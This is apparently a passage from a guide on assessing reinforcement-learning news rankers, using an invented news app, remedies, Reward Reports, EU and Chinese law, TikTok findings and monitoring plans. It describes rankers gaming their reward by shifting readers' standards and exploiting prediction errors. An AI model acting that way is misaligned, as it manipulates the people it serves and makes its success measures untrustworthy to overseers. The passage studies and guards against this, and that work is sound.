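Asking readers whether a story was worthwhile has a related weakness: a system that plans ahead can get more favourable answers by changing readers' standards. In an invented example, a reader answers one survey a day. She has a 60% chance of calling a solid report worthwhile. For a quarrel story the chance starts at 30% and rises by 5 percentage points each day the app shows her one, up to 90%. Over 30 days, reports would earn 18 favourable answers on average and quarrels 23.1, with the running totals equal after 13 days. A ranker rewarded for the month's total would therefore learn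 to show her quarrels until her standards changed, even if she answered every survey honestly.

Because few people answer surveys, the reward would consist mostly of predicted answers, and the ranker would favour articles that the prediction model overrates. Regular surveys of random readers can show where the predictions are wrong, but they cannot reveal a change in the readers' standards. To detect such a change, engineers can keep some survey questions out of the reward and ask people who do not use the new ranker to judge a sample of its articles. They can also count each answer only towards the list of articles shown just before it.

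Quality ratings avoid part of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues define quality as a score that does not depend on the reader. If editors rate an article's sourcing at 4 out of 5, the ranker cannot raise that rating by changing the reader. But if the reward counts the rating only when someone opens the article, the ranker can still increase its reward by changing what readers open, so the reward should count the rating for every article shown. Somebody also has to decide what good sourcing is and rate thousands of articles, probably with the help of a model whose ratings publishers will learn to raise.

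### Favouring what both sides value

Ranking across political divides, often called bridging, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of left-wing readers and 10% of right-wing readers value one article, while half of each group values another. If the groups are the same size, both articles average 50%, but a ranker that uses the lower of the two groups' percentages scores the first article 10 and the second 50. An internal Facebook study in 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that comments with politically diverse engagement tended to be of much higher quality.

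The largest public field test of such ideas is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The small reduction in affective polarisation reported earlier is an average across these five rankers, which worked in different ways.

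| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which a side takes an unexpected position | Not significant |
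| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

All five estimates were in the same direction, and the study was too small to show whether the rankers' effects differed. However, Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the textbook idea of bridging, did not have a clear effect on its own. The evidence is stronger for ranking hostile posts lower, which is also consistent with the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues.

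People with the new rankers felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, and the gap between the two ratings narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Their general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Reported experience of the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. Add News, which had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, also worsened experience the most, by 0.068 SD. The ranker that moved hostile posts down did not significantly worsen experience.

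Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker, because the extension did not work on phones and could not change what creators post. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also says the effects of a ranking change are permanent and could compound. The study's paper suggests instead that six months was long enough for the effects to level off. Some members of the team are building feeds for Bluesky, where users will be able to choose this kind of ranker.

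Agreement is also different from accuracy. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports an experiment in which a bridging algorithm sometimes increased consensus between liberals and conservatives, and a separate algorithm made their factual judgements more accurate. A news app that ranked only by shared approval might bury an accurate report that one side dislikes. The app could use the method more safely in its comment section. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) tested this use and found that people saw the re-ranked comments as more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

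### Letting readers state what they want

Users can correct a feed directly if the company gives them the means. Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to its short videos in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a more ambitious tool, built by Kolluri and colleagues, that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

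Few people use such controls. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where, on most of the platforms represented, no more than a few per cent of users used any control other than following accounts. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by adding prompts and making buttons more visible. Defaults matter even more. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes, 0.72% did so, whereas 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

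Controls that people rarely use, such as closing a post, can still improve the feed for everyone. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on such actions to predict what people would dislike. Inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%, and ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. Organised groups can abuse these signals, so platforms limit how much any one user's reports count.

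In the news app, a reader could ask for no more than one political article in ten this month, and the engineers could enforce the request as a long-term limit. A ranker with a 30-day horizon might then increase its reward by showing articles that lead readers to relax their limits. The engineers can prevent this by treating readers' settings as delicate too.

### What the remedies might cost the company

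A platform's owner may object that the app depends on engagement. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) explains that platforms rank by engagement because it increases retention. This fits the earlier comparisons with chronological feeds. For example, people whom Twitter kept on a largely chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Abandoning engagement altogether would therefore be expensive, but most of the remedies in this section keep it and add something else.

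Some of those additions benefited the platforms later. YouTube's switch to watch time lowered clicks at first but raised retention in the long run. The tests of quality rules at YouTube and Facebook also showed early losses followed by gains. At Pinterest, the revised penalty for very brief views raised time spent by 0.35% over a month and improved retention.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, average active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and the researchers do not know why. The results support their argument that a platform's current ranker may not be the best even for its own business, but they do not show that every platform can reduce polarisation without losing active time.

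Companies are also more likely to publish tests that went well, and most of the published tests ran for only a few weeks. Nobody has published a live test of path-specific objectives or of the preference-shift penalty. The owner's objection is strongest for the penalty, because in simulation the RL system trained with it got less engagement than a myopic one.

A company's rule for launching changes can prevent it from learning a remedy's long-term effect. If a remedy reduces visits by 1% for three months and then raises them by 0.5%, total visits break even after nine months. A company that relied on a two-week test would reject it. Even a lasting rise in retention would not prove the remedy safe.

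### Choosing for the news app

The choice depends on what the assessor found earlier.

| Finding | Remedy to try first | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The 30-day version brings readers back no more often than the next-day version | Drop the long horizon | Unplanned drift |
| The ranker gives up visits to change simulated readers, at a strength known to be realistic | Path-specific objective | Errors in the user model |
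| One reward term fills the top places with quarrels | Reduce that term and add a quality rating | Disputes about quality |
| Interests narrow, or small outlets lose their audience, even with a short horizon | Monthly limits for the app and for each reader | Effects that exposure does not capture |
| Hostility rises in the trial | Move hostile comments down | Probably most of the hostility |
| Readers keep hiding a subject that the app keeps showing | Enforce their requests as limits | Readers who never use the controls |

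In the running example, the forecast did not show whether the ranker would gain by changing its readers. A path-specific objective to remove any such gain would rely on the same inconclusive user model, whereas a next-day reward needs no such model. The next-day reward is therefore the better choice for launch, together with a quality rating and monthly limits on the quarrels that the new ranker had favoured.

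The engineers should rerun the earlier tests on this version, because a new reward can create new problems. They can limit the 30-day version to a small trial with readers who have agreed to it. If it brings those readers back on clearly more days, the engineers can train a path-specific version and see how many of the extra days remain.

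## Recording the assessment, meeting legal duties and monitoring after launch

The news app's owner has chosen a ranker with a next-day reward, a quality rating and monthly limits on stories about political quarrels. The reasons for these choices are scattered across code, test results, emails and the memories of engineers who may leave. If readers become more hostile a year after launch, the company may be unable to work out which assumption failed, because nobody remembers what it expected. The assessor therefore records the choices, reasons and expectations in one document before launch and keeps it up to date afterwards. The law requires the largest platforms to do some of this.

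### Reward Reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that systems that learn from feedback have a Reward Report, which records what the system optimises, why its designers chose that goal and what would make them reconsider. The proposal starts from four design choices, each with its own risk. The last column applies them to the news app.

| Design choice | Risk | In the news app |
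|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | Inappropriate flow: information passes between roles or settings that people expect to stay separate | To plan over 30 days, the app has to link what someone reads at work with what they read at midnight |
| What counts as reward | Reward hacking: the system earns reward in a way nobody wanted | Readers come back only to check replies to an angry comment |
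| What information to leave out | Regulatory capture, which usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees | The app records clicks but not distress, and a regulator who depends on its data cannot ask about distress |
| Whether several systems learn at once | Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure | Rival apps all train on return visits, which become a poorer sign of whether readers value an app |

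The right planning horizon depends on the activity, so Gilbert and colleagues do not treat a long one as bad in itself. A self-driving car that plans over too short a horizon may brake hard at every stop sign, while one that plans too far ahead may drive so slowly to save fuel that it angers the drivers behind it. Designers therefore have to justify the horizon they choose.

A report also has to change after launch. Designers can describe in advance how a feed will respond to a reader's clicks and how often they will retrain it, but they can rarely foresee how newspapers, rival apps or video makers will respond to the feed. Gilbert and colleagues call these responses exogenous feedback, and because of them any report written before launch will be partly wrong.

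Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a template with six sections:

1. System details: who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact.
2. Optimisation intent: the goal, the measures in the reward, and the measures that the designers watch but leave out of it.
3. Institutional interface: who is affected, and how they can contest a decision.
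4. Implementation: the reward formula, the data, the algorithm and the retraining schedule.
5. Evaluation: the tests before launch, and how far their results apply to real use.
6. Maintenance: when to revisit the report, which events force an earlier revision, and a log of changes.

The maintenance section is the main difference between this template and a model card, an older kind of document that describes a model at one moment. The template also covers supervised systems that a company keeps retraining, so the news app could have used it for its click predictor.

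Few people seem to have taken up Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues wrote examples for a game-playing system, a film recommender, a traffic-control project and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Meta's designers helped with the chatbot report. Gilbert and colleagues also invited others to contribute to a public collection. But no company appears to have published a report for a commercial feed, so there is no evidence yet that writing one leads to better decisions.

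### A short report for the news app

This shortened report is for a launch on 1 March 2027. The figures are invented, and some come from earlier examples.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Readers come back because yesterday's articles were worth their time |
| Horizon | One day (discount factor 0). Engineers may not choose between versions by comparing 30-day visits. The 30-day version runs only in a trial with 5,000 readers who agreed to it |
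| Reward | 1 if the reader returns the next day, plus 0.2 × the average sourcing rating (0 to 1) of all articles shown |
| Limits | Political quarrels fill at most 7% of all places in a month, and at most 12% for any one reader |
| Assumptions about readers | One day is too short for the ranker to gain much by changing them. Most people who return do so because they value the app |
| Forecast for interests | After a year, readers click 12–14% of the political headlines in a common test set (12% under the old ranker) |
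| Forecast for hostility | After a year, between 0.01 SD below and 0.03 SD above the holdout |
| Forecast for supply | 5.4 quarrel stories per 100 articles by 1 September 2027 (range 5.2 to 5.9), up from 5 |
| Known gaps | Visits prompted by notifications count in full. No trial lasted more than six months. A model predicts most of the sourcing ratings |
| Triggers for a review | Hostility more than 0.03 SD above the holdout; political clicks more than 2 percentage points above it; more than 6 quarrel stories per 100 articles, with no similar rise at other newspapers |
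| Triggers for a rollback | Hostility more than 0.055 SD above the holdout; serious harm to any reader that the ranker probably contributed to |
| Next revision | 1 June 2027, and before any change to the reward, the horizon or the recorded state |

The report should state both the company's objective and the ranker's reward, because they differ. The company wants people to return for good articles, but the ranker receives the same reward when someone returns out of worry. The second assumption about readers concerns this difference, and the surveys after launch will test that assumption.

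The supply forecast uses the earlier method. If quarrel stories are limited to 7% of the places, each one gets about 1.43 times as many places as any other article, and the supply is forecast to rise from 5 to about 5.4 per 100 articles. Without the limit, the forecast was 7 per 100.

The log of changes starts after launch. Suppose the engineers raise the weight of the sourcing rating from 0.2 to 0.3 in May. They record the date, the reason, who approved the change and the results of the repeated tests. If readers' hostility starts to rise in July, the assessor can see that the reward changed two months earlier.

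### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed rules on feeds. Its strictest duties apply to platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

| Article | Applies to | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | All online platforms except small ones | Explain in the terms and conditions the main criteria the recommender uses and why they matter |
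| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on them. The assessment has to cover the design of recommenders |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include testing and adapting recommenders |
| 37 | Very large platforms | Pay for an independent audit every year |
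| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling |
| 40 | Very large platforms | Give data to regulators and approved researchers, and explain to regulators how recommenders work and how the company tests them |
| 42 | Very large platforms | Publish the risk assessments and audit reports, with confidential parts removed if necessary |

The systemic risks include negative effects on civic debate, elections, minors and people's mental well-being. The Act does not define "critical impact", but replacing a very large feed's entire ranker and its reward would be a strong candidate. Researchers can ask for the results of A/B tests as well as samples of posts, since the Commission's 2025 rules on data access mention such results as an example. These could include a comparison of two horizons.

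If the news app has 400,000 readers, the duties for very large platforms do not apply to it. Article 27 might apply, depending on the company's size and on whether it hosts articles for newspapers or publishes them under its own editorial responsibility. The owner needs a lawyer to determine whether it does.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies of any size. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The company does not need to have intended the harm. A ranker that made its readers 0.03 SD more hostile would probably not meet these conditions, since it would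 be hard to identify a particular decision or a significant harm. One that learned to show distressed readers ever more distressing articles would be more likely to break the law.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, deal with some of the same problems more directly. Providers may not set up algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must review their algorithms regularly, tell users the basic principles behind them, and let users switch off personalised recommendations or delete the labels the system has attached to them. Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules also require providers to promote values the state favours, so they protect users from the company's influence more than from the government's.

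Two further EU laws are still proposals. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would forbid social media and video platforms from encouraging compulsive use by minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists some of the designs the Act names, including endless feeds without meaningful breaks and mechanisms that pressure people to return regularly or lose benefits. Reports differ on how far the Act would restrict the reward. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that recommenders would have to stop using implicit engagement signals for minors altogether. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes a weaker rule against relying on such signals alone.

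The Commission published the other proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November. It would replace an existing directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

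### What regulators and courts have examined

The Commission's first findings on addictive design mostly concerned features around the feed. In February 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA because of its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It suggested disabling infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). In July it made similar preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook (Slaughter and May, *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*).

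In November the European Commission issued its third set of preliminary findings against TikTok that year, which examined the ranking more closely than the earlier ones. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told Martin that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the suspected harm comes from repetition. In their tests, TikTok's methods for varying the feed did not work, and tapping "not interested" stopped helping after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time.

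TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can still contest the evidence. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

TikTok had already acknowledged part of the problem in its 2025 risk assessment. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines what the company wrote about repeated exposure to similar videos. TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rated the category medium-high before countermeasures and medium after them. It cited removals of rule-breaking videos as evidence, but the models meant to vary the feed work on videos that follow the rules. The removals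 are therefore no evidence of whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme. TikTok also did not state how much repetition it tolerates.

US courts have mostly debated whether anyone can sue over a feed or regulate it at all, because the First Amendment protects speech and Section 230 of a 1996 law shields online services from liability for what others post.

| Case | Court and year | Outcome |
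|---|---|---|
| Moody v. NetChoice | Supreme Court, 2024 | Choosing posts under a platform's own content standards is protected speech. The court left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour |
| Anderson v. TikTok | Third Circuit, 2024 | TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, so Section 230 does not block a suit over a dangerous challenge |
| M.P. v. Meta | Fourth Circuit, 2025 | Section 230 does block a suit over an algorithm that allegedly helped to radicalise a murderer |
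| NetChoice v. Bonta | Ninth Circuit, 2025 | California may enforce most of its law on "addictive feeds" for minors while the case continues |

The question the Supreme Court left open matters most for RL. A ranker that learns only from return visits applies no content standards of its own, so it may have weaker constitutional protection than one with editorial rules. The news app's sourcing rating and limits on quarrels would strengthen its owner's claim to that protection.

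In 2026 a US decision awarded $6 million in damages against two companies over their design choices. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) considers the sum insignificant for companies worth trillions, but notes that the precedent could affect design choices.

None of these cases depends on how far ahead a recommender counts reward. The November case against TikTok comes closest to examining the reward, because it concerns which signals the feed should learn from. California's law defines an addictive feed by its use of information about the user, so it does not distinguish between a ranker that optimizes immediate reward and one that optimizes reward over 30 days.

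Guidance for platforms goes slightly further. 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines on minors, recommenders should prioritise what children say they want and use engagement signals only in the child's best interests. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, wants the guidelines to require platforms to optimise for long-term user value, meaning outcomes that fit people's considered, forward-looking preferences. Rewarding a recommender for return visits over 30 days would not meet this requirement just because the reward is long-term.

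### Monitoring after launch

The news app needs measures that move at different speeds, because a limit can fail overnight while opinions take months to change.

| Measure | How often | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Share of quarrels in readers' feeds, including the 2% of readers who see the most | Daily | The monthly limits |
| Complaints, topics hidden, visits after midnight | Weekly | Holdout |
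| Clicks on the common set of headlines | Monthly | Holdout |
| Survey of hostility, knowledge of the week's events and satisfaction with the app | Every three months | Holdout, including people who have deleted the app |
| Quarrel stories and court reports supplied | Every three months | Similar newspapers that do not supply the app |
| Reward formula, recorded state and retraining schedule | At every release | The Reward Report |

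Sensible thresholds depend on the size of the holdout. The 2% suggested earlier would be too small for an app with 400,000 readers. If a fifth of the people invited answer the survey, a 2% holdout would yield 1,600 answers, and a harmless ranker would exceed the review threshold of 0.03 SD by chance in about 12% of surveys. A 10% holdout would yield 8,000 answers and cut this to about 0.5%. With the larger holdout, a ranker that really raised hostility by 0.05 SD would trigger a review in about 95% of surveys. The rollback threshold is 0.055 SD because an estimate that high puts the entire 95% confidence interval above 0.03.

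Surveys are less useful for protecting small groups. Only about 160 holdout readers among the 2% most exposed to quarrels would answer, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.23 SD but not one much smaller. The app has to rely on logs, complaints and interviews for these readers. Monthly headline tests are more precise than surveys because they don't depend on people answering. If 20,000 holdout readers each see one political headline, the app can measure the difference in click rates to within about half a percentage point.

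A holdout can also harm the people in it. Martin recounts the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Bloomberg reported that he was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not get a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Users in the news app's holdout should keep the old ranker but get every safety measure when everyone else does, even if that makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the new ranker turns out to be clearly safer, the company should end the holdout.

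The report has to name someone who may stop the ranker. The head of product is a poor choice, because the company judges that person's work by return visits. The owner could give the power to the standards editor and a deputy, so that one of them is always on duty. Either can switch everyone back to the old ranker within an hour without asking permission. Switching the new one back on should take longer and require a written explanation, repeated tests and the assessor's agreement. The company might allow two weeks for a review, then switch the ranker off unless the editor has decided in writing to keep it.

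Before launch, the engineers should practise a rollback by moving 1% of readers back to the old ranker for a day. The holdout also helps with this because it keeps the old ranker running and trained on current news. A rollback changes what readers see the next morning, but it does not bring back a court desk that a newspaper has closed, which is one reason to set the review thresholds low.

### Paperwork and outside checks

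Reports like these can become mere paperwork. In its risk assessment, TikTok named the risk, rated it and listed countermeasures, yet the Commission still found that the company had not properly analysed the problem. A Reward Report could fail in the same way, since anyone can fill in its six sections with vague answers.

The report should make predictions that later results could prove wrong. Almost any outcome would fit a rating of "medium risk", but an assessor can check a forecast of 5.2 to 5.9 quarrel stories per 100 articles by 1 September against the actual count. The assessor can also ask which result for each entry would force the company to change the feed, because an entry has no practical use if no result would do so.

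However, a frank report can be used against the company that wrote it. The Commission pointed out that TikTok had identified some of the risks itself, and a cautious lawyer might therefore advise writing less. That would be bad advice for a very large platform, because the DSA requires the assessment and leaving out a risk can also be a breach. A small news app has no such duty, so its owner will have reason to write a frank report only if they value the information more than the protection of not having it.

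The harder objection is that outsiders cannot check whether the reward described in a report is the one in the code. Even X's published code left out the weights of the network that makes the predictions. Regulators can still find out a good deal. The Commission told Martin that it had obtained internal documents and data, analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and other experts, and did not need the exact algorithm. It keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them, which makes its results harder for anyone else to check.

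Tests of that kind show what a feed recommends, but only the company or an auditor with full access can test whether changing users increases the system's reward. The company behind the news app could voluntarily hire an auditor. It could also give an outside body a dated copy of the report before launch, so that nobody can quietly revise the forecasts later.

In one check, the auditor picks 1,000 training records at random, recalculates the reward for each from the raw logs using the formula in the report, and compares the results with the rewards used in training. If all 1,000 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all training records have mismatched rewards. The auditor also has to read the records of past launches to check that nobody chose between versions by comparing 30-day visits.
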